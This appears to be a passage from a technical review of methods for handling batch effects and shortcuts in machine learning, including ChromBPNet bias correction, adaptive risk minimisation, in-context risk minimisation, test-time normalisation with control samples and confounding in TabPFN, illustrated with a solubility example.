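Genomics regularly uses this approach, with better data for training the biased model. Researchers find active stretches of DNA by letting an enzyme cut the accessible parts of the genome and counting the cuts. The enzyme cuts some DNA sequences more readily than others, so the pattern of cuts reflects both the biology and the enzyme's bias. *ChromBPNet* (Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict cuts in inactive background regions, where the enzyme's bias is present but the signal of interest is largely absent. It then freezes that network, trains a larger one on what the small network doesn't explain in active regions, and disconnects the small network to get corrected predictions.

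ATAC-seq and DNase-seq cut DNA with different enzymes, so their cut patterns for the same cells should match once enzyme bias is removed. Pampari and colleagues compared the patterns using a distance that is 0 when they are identical. The average distance was 0.81 between the measurements, 0.58 between uncorrected predictions and 0.26 between corrected ones. This agreement is better evidence that the bias was removed than accuracy on familiar data, because models that kept their enzymes' preferences would disagree. Two models would also agree if both had lost the same real signal, but the corrected patterns revealed footprints of known DNA-binding proteins that were obscured in the raw data.

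This success may not extend to a single numerical target. ChromBPNet predicts the total number of cuts with a squared-error loss and the positions of the cuts with a different loss. The enzyme's preference mainly distorted the positions. Across active regions, the correlation between the bias network's predicted totals and the measured totals was only −0.16, so there was little bias in the totals to remove.

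The correction also depends on the quality of the bias model. One trained on purified DNA, without the proteins that normally package it, left part of the enzyme's preference in the corrected predictions. Researchers therefore check both networks. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* confirmed that the bias network had learned the enzyme's preferred sequences and not those of DNA-binding proteins, then used it to train 1,015 models. *Epigenomic landscape of single vascular cells reflects developmental origin and disease risk* retrained any model that still responded strongly to the enzyme's preferred sequence with the bias network disconnected.

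In *DNA-aware evaluation and debiasing of sequence-to-function models*, Cakmakci and Li (2026) tested how easily another network could reconstruct hidden DNA letters from a pattern of cuts. Most models' predicted patterns revealed more of the DNA than real measurements did, but ChromBPNet's corrected predictions were closer to the measurements. Cakmakci and Li suggest that training in stages may explain this difference. Removing the enzyme's preference also removes some information about the DNA, which could account for part of it.

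### Who receives the shared signal

Background regions help because they show the bias without the signal. Most pooled data sets have no such examples, so the order of fitting determines which part of the model accounts for variation that either could explain. The next table shows this for the solubility example. One part of the model is a linear function of the descriptor $z$, and the other is an offset for each laboratory. The part fitted second is fitted only to the residuals of the first. Errors in the table are mean squared errors.

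| Order of fitting | Weight on $z$ | Offsets for A and B | Error of the sum | Error of the sum after the swap | Error of the $z$ part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptor first | 0.91 | ±0.18 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Both together | 0.67 | ±0.67 | 0.33 | 2.11 | 0.78 |
| Laboratory first | 0.18 | ±2 | 0.82 | 13.9 | 3.36 |

The gap of four log units between the laboratories comes from real chemical differences, but the laboratory's identity also predicts it. Fitting the laboratory first assigns the whole gap to the offsets and leaves the descriptor with a weight of 0.18. Dropping the offsets at test time, as DRiFt would, then gives an error of 3.36, not far below the error of 5 from a constant guess. Fitting the descriptor first gives the most robust model, but the modeller must already know that $z$ is the intrinsic feature. In CLaP, both branches receive the whole molecule and train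 at the same time, so the correlation targets have to replace that knowledge.

Statisticians have long warned about fitting in stages. Freckleton (2002), in *On the Misuse of Residuals in Ecology*, criticises using regression on residuals in place of multiple regression. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* warns that regression on residuals can bias the estimated effect sizes, and recommends ordinarily including the covariate in the model. Including the covariate is a good way to estimate the descriptor's effect within a laboratory, which is 0.67 here, but it doesn't by itself give the best predictor for a new laboratory, as the last column shows. Centring avoids the bias because it removes the laboratory means from both the descriptor and the target.

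When one part of the model is a neural network, even fitting both parts together doesn't determine how the prediction is divided between them. *deepregression* (2021), a software package, demonstrates this on 1,000 simulated examples of $y=2x+\text{noise}$, using a model that adds a linear term in $x$ to a network that also receives $x$. The network can take over some or all of the linear effect without changing the sum. Projecting the network's output so that it is uncorrelated with $x$ returns the effect of 2 to the linear term. *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (2023) describes the same projection as a way to guarantee that the structured part is identifiable. The projection assigns any effect that both parts could represent to the structured part, so the descriptor's weight is 0.91 if the modeller puts the descriptor there, and the laboratory offsets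 are ±2 if the modeller puts the laboratory there instead.

Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, measured how much performance is lost when the shared signal is attributed to the shortcut. They studied automatic quality scores for text and code, and subtracted the part of each score that surface features such as length could predict. In a simulation where the surface feature was unrelated to true quality, the subtraction raised the score's AUROC for quality from 0.783 to 0.951. When the two had a correlation of 0.8, the subtraction lowered the AUROC from 0.933 to 0.737. A linear subtraction can also leave surface information in the score in another form. On one real data set, the subtraction made it easier for a nonlinear model to recover a surface-based decision from the score, and the measure of recoverability rose from 0.581 to 0.827.

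The subtraction helped on examples that surface features misclassified in seven observational tests, but in all seven it lowered agreement with the correct labels over the full data. Weon and Kang also found simulated cases in which the subtraction did harm even though every check made beforehand was favourable. Their clearest success was an experiment on computer code in which they changed only the comments, so they knew that correctness had stayed the same. The subtraction reduced the effect of the comments by about 0.12 and changed the score's margin between correct and faulty code by less than 0.01.

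## When using the context works better than removing it

A model that discards context also discards information about measurement conditions. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) argues that invariance methods therefore remove too much useful signal. It proposes that a model should instead use context to infer its environment and adapt its predictions. Two earlier results fit this view. SCBD lost accuracy on familiar batches as it removed more context, and CLaP's error on new scaffolds rose without its context branch.

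Mixed-effects models already adapt to known batches. Adapting to a new batch with no measured targets requires a group of inputs from that batch and training data from similar batches.

The solubility example shows the possible gain (this calculation is illustrative, not a published result). The descriptor $z$ is again the true log S plus noise of variance 0.5. In a laboratory whose compounds average $m$, the best prediction is $0.667z+0.333m$. For a new laboratory $m$ is unknown, but the average $\bar z$ of its compounds' descriptors estimates it:

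$$\hat y=0.667\,z+0.333\,\bar z .$$

With $n$ compounds, the mean squared error is $0.333+0.167/n$, or 0.34 for 20 compounds, both before and after laboratories A and B swap projects. The error of a model that recognises house style rises from 0.33 to 2.11 when the laboratories swap, and the best linear model of $z$ alone has an error of 0.45.

### When a group of inputs helps

Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, derived two conditions that must hold before a group $G$ of unlabelled inputs from environment $e$ can improve the best possible prediction from $x$:

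$$I(e;G\mid x)>0,\qquad I(y;e\mid x)>0 .$$

Here $I$ is mutual information conditional on the input $x$. The group helps only if it reveals something about the environment that the single input doesn't, and if knowing the environment improves the prediction. These two conditions are also sufficient if the group identifies the environment completely. A modeller can check both conditions by training models with and without the group or the environment label. On the PACS pictures, a single image reveals its style almost perfectly, so the group adds almost nothing.

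Some shifts can't be detected from the inputs. If a new laboratory's solubility assay reads half a log unit too high, its molecules look the same as before, so no method that receives only the molecules can correct for the offset.

In a regression test, Müller and colleagues predicted bicycle rentals from the weather, with seasons as environments and winter held out. Adding a group of inputs lowered the mean squared error from 2.21 to 2.09 on familiar seasons and from 6.08 to 5.7 in winter. The winter improvement is within the 0.4 uncertainty of the 5.7 figure. Both models did far worse in winter than in familiar seasons.

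The group was much more useful for recognising that winter was new. A score based on the group separated winter from the training seasons perfectly (AUROC of 1), while a score based on single inputs reached 0.58. Such a score can trigger a switch to a safer model. On Colored MNIST, switching to an invariant model in unfamiliar environments gave 84.1% accuracy on familiar data and 73.1% after the colours reversed, where an ordinary model scored 10.2%. The researchers assumed a suitable invariant model was already available.

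### Adaptive risk minimisation

Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, train a model for its performance after adaptation. The method, ARM, has a prediction network $f$ with parameters $\theta$ and an adaptation function $h$ with parameters $\phi$:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathbb E_e\Bigl[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\bigl(f(x_k;\theta'),y_k\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad \theta'=h(\theta,x_1,\dots,x_K;\phi).$$

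Each training step picks one acquisition batch and draws $K$ examples from it. The function $h$ adjusts the prediction network using only the inputs of these examples. The algorithm then compares the predictions with the targets and updates $\theta$ and $\phi$ to reduce the errors. At test time, $h$ adjusts the network for a new batch in the same way, without targets.

In ARM-CML, a version of adaptive risk minimization (ARM), a context network turns each input into a vector and passes the average over the mini-batch to the prediction network. Each mini-batch has to come from a single source. On handwriting from new writers, ARM-CML classified 85.7% of characters correctly, compared with 81.5% when training mixed writers within each mini-batch and 80.1% for empirical risk minimization (ERM).

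A linear example shows what this training can learn. Suppose laboratories differ both in their compounds and in an offset that affects $z$. Let the laboratories' true averages have variance $V_m$ around an overall mean $m_0$, and let the offsets have mean zero and variance $V_o$. If the two are independent and normally distributed, and each laboratory supplies many compounds, the best prediction is

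$$\hat y=m_0+0.667\,(z-\bar z)+g\,(\bar z-m_0),\qquad g=\frac{V_m}{V_m+V_o}.$$

If only the compounds differ, $g=1$, which gives the earlier formula. If only the offsets differ, $g=0$, so the model should use the laboratory's average only to cancel the offset, by subtracting that average from $z$. ARM-CML can learn $g$ from the training batches, but the learned value suits a new batch only if that batch's average differs for similar reasons.

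### Earlier examples as the environment

Gupta and colleagues replace the average with a transformer that can attend to individual examples. Their method, in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), draws a sequence from one environment and learns to predict each target from its own input and the inputs before it:

$$\hat y_i=h(x_i;\,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

At test time, ICRM's sequence contains unlabelled inputs from the new environment, unlike a language model's usual few-shot prompt, which includes answers.

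They explain the benefit with a linear regression,

$$y=\alpha x_1+\beta\mu_2^e+\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_2^e$ is the average of a second feature, $x_2$, in environment $e$. The average could reveal an instrument's calibration, for example, while a single value of $x_2$ mixes calibration with other influences. As an illustration, let $\alpha=\beta=1$, let $x_1$ have variance 1, and let $x_2$ have variance 1 both within and between environments and a correlation of 0.5 with $x_1$ within them. ERM on $x_1$ and $x_2$ then gives $x_1$ a weight of 0.71 instead of 1, and its mean squared error exceeds the noise by 0.43. A model that also receives $\mu_2^e$ finds the correct weight and has no excess error. Gupta and colleagues supply this average directly in their analysis, whereas a real transformer has to learn to compute it.

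In their theory, ICRM behaves like ERM when it has no context and approaches an environment's own best predictor as the context grows. They prove a guarantee for new environments in a two-class Gaussian model. It requires the new environment's parameters to be closer to those of a training environment than to those of any training environment with its classes swapped, so it does not cover a sufficiently complete reversal.

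The experiments were on image classification. The table gives average accuracy on new environments, with 0 or 100 unlabelled context images. The last column shows results for a version trained on sequences that mixed all environments.

| Data set | ERM | ICRM, 0 images | ICRM, 100 images | Mixed training, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
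| Rotated digits | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Tumours (Camelyon17) | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Corrupted photographs | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

Only the first two rows clearly support adaptation to an environment. On Camelyon17, ICRM achieved its whole gain without any context, and adding context slightly lowered its accuracy. Training on mixed environments worked just as well on both Camelyon17 and the corrupted photographs. Something else about ICRM's training must explain most of the gains on these two datasets. ARM scored only 59.7% on Camelyon17 with 100 context images, below ERM.

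### Normalising with the new batch's own statistics

Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each internal feature and divide by a standard deviation. At test time, these layers normally use averages stored during training. Test-time normalisation replaces these averages with statistics from the new batch, which requires no targets or retraining. ARM-BN also uses single-batch statistics during training, so the network learns to work with them.

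*Closing the Domain Gap in Biomedical Imaging by In-Context Control Samples* (Sanchez-Fernandez, Pinetz and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on JUMP-CP, a large collection of images of drug-treated cells. The task was to identify which of eight mechanisms a drug acts by. The table gives accuracy on new batches from the training laboratory (laboratory 3) and on transfers between two laboratories.

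| Method | New batches | Laboratory 3 to 8 | Laboratory 8 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.862 | 0.670 | 0.498 |
| DANN | 0.911 | 0.639 | 0.324 |
| New-batch statistics | 0.928 | 0.838 | 0.787 |
| ARM-BN | 0.935 | 0.874 | 0.795 |

Within a laboratory, ARM-BN came close to the 0.939 accuracy achieved on familiar batches. DANN, which removes context, also improved accuracy within a laboratory, but across laboratories it did worse than no adaptation.

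*BatchBench* (Topf, Sanchez-Fernandez and Klambauer, 2026) sets a harder task, identifying 2,000 compounds in images from four unseen laboratories, which also had a different mix of compounds. Accuracy was 0.175 without adaptation, 0.170 with DANN, 0.244 with new-batch statistics and 0.260 with ARM-BN. Most of the gain came from eight compounds with strong effects and thousands of training images each. ARM-BN raised accuracy from 0.465 to 0.665 for those eight, but only from 0.012 to 0.035 for a library of 293 other compounds.

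Regression results are more mixed. Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Test-time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment*, compared $R^2$ on shifted data:

| Task and shift | No adaptation | New-batch statistics | Subspace alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, from clean to corrupted photographs | −0.678 | 0.654 | 0.731 |
| Head pose, from one gender to the other | 0.706 | 0.746 | 0.778 |
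| Digit value, from street numbers to handwriting | 0.406 | 0.396 | 0.511 |
| House prices, from inland to coastal areas | 0.605 | 0.318 | 0.639 |

Their own method, subspace alignment, is based on the observation that a regression network's features vary along few directions. The street-number network had 2,048 features, which varied along only 14. The method finds the main directions in the training data and gives more weight to those that affect the output. It then adjusts the normalisation layers until the new data have the same mean and variance as the training data along each direction.

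Adachi and colleagues attribute the failures of simpler methods to distortion of these directions. On house prices, using the new batch's statistics may also have erased real differences between inland and coastal areas. Losing those differences can't be the whole explanation, because subspace alignment also matches the averages, yet it improved the predictions.

These gains are consistent with Müller and colleagues' proof that context can't help if only the inputs' distribution changes, the kind of shift Adachi and colleagues assume. The proof concerns the best possible predictor. A network trained only on clean photographs hasn't learned that predictor for blurred ones, so adaptation can still correct its mistakes.

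### When a plate holds more high values than usual

Normalising a new plate with its own average removes real differences as well as technical ones, just as centring within training batches does. In an invented example, the training plates have an average log S of −3, and a new plate's instrument reads 0.5 too high. One model uses the readings as they are. Another subtracts the plate's average reading and adds −3. A third estimates the offset from four reference samples with known log S, each read with a noise variance of 0.04. The table gives each model's mean squared error, excluding noise in the other compounds' readings.

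| True average of the new plate | No adaptation | Centring on the plate | Four reference samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, as in training | 0.25 | 0 | 0.01 |
| −2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| −2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.01 |

Centring each plate's readings does more harm than good when the real difference between plates is larger than the instrument's error. The readings alone aren't enough to tell when this happens, because an average of −1.5 could come from compounds that average −2 and an instrument offset of 0.5, or from ordinary compounds that average 0 and an offset of −1.5. Dividing by the plate's spread causes a similar problem, because it stretches the small differences on a plate of similar compounds to the usual range.

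Sanchez-Fernandez and colleagues produced this failure by changing the mix of drug mechanisms in new batches. With the most uneven mix, ARM-BN's accuracy fell to 0.228, while the unadapted model stayed at 0.862. Every training plate had all eight drugs, so nothing in training taught the network that a plate's average could reflect which drugs were on it.

Their remedy, CS-ARM-BN, adds images of untreated control cells to the group that determines the statistics, in training and at test time. Its accuracy with the most uneven mix was 0.894. They compare the expected squared errors of three estimates of a plate's offset, using $L$ treated samples, $C$ controls or both:

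$$\bar\mu^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{L},\qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{C},\qquad \Bigl(\frac{L}{L+C}\Bigr)^2\bar\mu^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{L+C}.$$

Here $\bar\mu$ is the average real effect of the treatments and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single sample. With 28 treated samples, four controls and $\sigma^2=1$, using both is best when $\bar\mu=0.25$, with an error of 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the treated samples alone and 0.25 for the controls alone. When $\bar\mu=1$, the controls alone are best, with an error of 0.25, compared with 1.04 for the treated samples alone and 0.80 for both.

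The experimental results don't fully match these formulas. On transfer from laboratory 3 to 8 with the most uneven mix, using both kinds of sample gave an accuracy of 0.825, compared with 0.663 for controls alone. The formulas cover only the mean, and the spread of untreated cells may be a poor estimate of the spread of treated cells. Controls also gave no advantage on BatchBench, where CS-ARM-BN scored 0.256 and ARM-BN 0.260. Controls help most clearly when the mix of samples changes drastically.

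### Labelled context can contain the shortcut

Labelled examples in the context don't prevent shortcuts if the examples have the same confounding as the training data. *Entangled by Design* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) studied this with TabPFN, a pretrained transformer that predicts from a table of labelled examples without changing its weights. In the simulation, each hospital record contains a health signal $C$, an equipment artefact $S$ multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, and noise. A hidden factor influences both $S$ and the outcome.

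For ridge regression on the context examples, with $C$ and $S$ uncorrelated and each of variance 1, the weights approach

$$w_C=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(C,y)}{1+\lambda},\qquad w_S=\frac{\alpha\operatorname{Cov}(S,y)}{\alpha^2+\lambda}.$$

No finite penalty $\lambda$ makes $w_S$ zero, and neither do more examples. To measure reliance on the artefact, the researchers swapped $S$ between hospitals, recorded how far the prediction moved, and divided this by the movement from swapping $C$. With a strong artefact, increasing the context from 16 to 512 examples raised this ratio from 2.0 to 3.5 for ridge regression and from 3.1 to 5.0 for TabPFN. With a weak artefact, more context lowered the ratio for both models, so extra examples increased relative reliance on whichever signal was already dominant.

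Two changes to the context reduced the ratio, but a lower ratio didn't always mean better predictions. In a setting where TabPFN's ratio was 5.8, balanced sampling, with equal numbers of examples from each hospital, lowered the ratio to 2.2 and the root mean squared error on new hospitals from 3.49 to 3.18. Adding copies of the examples, with the copies given another hospital's artefacts, lowered the ratio to 0.07, but the error rose slightly to 3.54. On real pancreas-cell data with an artificially confounded target, such copies raised the error from 1.74 to 9.12, while balanced sampling lowered it to 1.64.

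Under the simulation's equations, a model could also adapt to each hospital without labels. $S$ and the outcome have the same covariance within every hospital, and only the average of $S$ differs between hospitals. Subtracting each hospital's average of $S$ would therefore remove the harmful shift and keep the useful information about the hidden factor. This would fail if the hidden factor's average also differed between hospitals.

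In-context regression can also fail without confounding. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) tested transformers with enough noise-free examples to determine a polynomial exactly. Models that were nearly perfect on familiar distributions became much less accurate when the inputs or polynomials came from unfamiliar ones. A pretrained model may therefore predict poorly on a new batch even when it is given correct labelled examples from that batch.

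### The cost of reference samples

Unlabelled adaptation requires a group of inputs from the new batch but no extra measurements. The group can be small. When Zhang and colleagues supplied images one at a time, ARM came close to its full accuracy after 10 rotated digits or 25 corrupted photographs.

Reference samples take up space and laboratory time. In the public part of *BatchBench*, the eight positive-control compounds fill about 32 wells per plate on average, but correcting for a simple offset takes far fewer. In the solubility example, one reference sample gives an expected squared error of 0.04, which is lower than the error from centring whenever the plate's true average differs from the usual one by more than 0.2 log units.

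Reference samples with known targets can also reveal an error in the target measurement, which doesn't affect the inputs. One known value can correct only an offset. Correcting the slope too requires at least two, far enough apart that measurement noise doesn't dominate the difference between them.

For more complicated shifts, labels can help much more than unlabelled inputs. When Adachi and colleagues fine-tuned their networks with labels from the new data, $R^2$ was 0.874 on handwritten digits and 0.729 on coastal house prices, compared with 0.511 and 0.639 for subspace alignment. They treat the fine-tuned results as upper bounds, so the figures don't show how much of the gain a few labels would bring.
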